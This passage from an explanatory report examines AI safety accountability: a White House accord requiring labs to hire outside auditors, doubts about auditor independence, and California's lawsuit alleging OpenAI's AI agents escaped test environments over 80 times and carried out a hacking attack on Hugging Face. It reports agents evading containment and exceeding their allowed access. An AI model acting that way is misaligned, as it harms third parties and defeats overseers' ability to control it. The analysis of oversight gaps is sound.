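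Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. In early December the companies agreed on dates. Each will form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

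This leaves little time for a serious first audit. An auditor who starts on 31 December would have a month before the board committee meets, and the standards she is supposed to check may not exist until that day. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

The accord is also vague about who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not define independence, set qualifications or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might have helped design the controls it assesses, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the criticism is sound, and the Gujarat experiment supports the worry about conflicts of interest.

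If the auditor can read the testers' original reports and take her own report straight to the board committee, the accord could bring the original version of a softened finding to people who can act on it. If she sees only what managers give her, she will repeat their version with more authority. The published commitments leave this open. They also focus on models that get into computer systems in unexpected ways, so an auditor could do everything the companies promised without asking about the managers in charge of the image generator.

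### What a lawsuit can uncover

Prosecutors and courts can demand documents that a company would not hand over voluntarily. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026 and sued it on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of AI agents in tests more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 of these incidents.

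If those figures are right, the investigation uncovered dozens of incidents that the public had not heard about. The figures don't establish suppression in the sense used here, because OpenAI's executives may have known about all 80. The company may also have considered some of them too minor to publish.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped from their test environment. If staff missed the signs, the monitoring was too weak. If staff saw the signs and told executives, the executives overruled them. If a manager kept the signs from executives, that was suppression. Internal messages could show which of these happened, and the state can seek them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side requests relevant documents from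 the other.

OpenAI disputes the state's account. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a company spokesperson's response that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. The spokesperson also said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations, and a company that resists can make this route very slow.

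California wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of its unfair competition law, so the deterrent depends heavily on how the court counts violations. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, which is far less than a typical delay costs, and $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

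Lawsuits can also make companies more secretive. A manager who expects a court to read his emails may give hints in person instead of writing them down, or ask lawyers to commission the tests in the hope of keeping the results confidential. Testers might also write fewer frank reports. Requiring companies to keep the original test records would help, but those records would not include a manager's spoken hint that the red team should go easy on the blue team.

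Unlike the accord and the new state laws, lawsuits can address everyday harms to individual users. Boone reported that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving the model. If those cases reach discovery, the states could ask whether anyone at OpenAI had tested for these harms before release, and what happened to the results.
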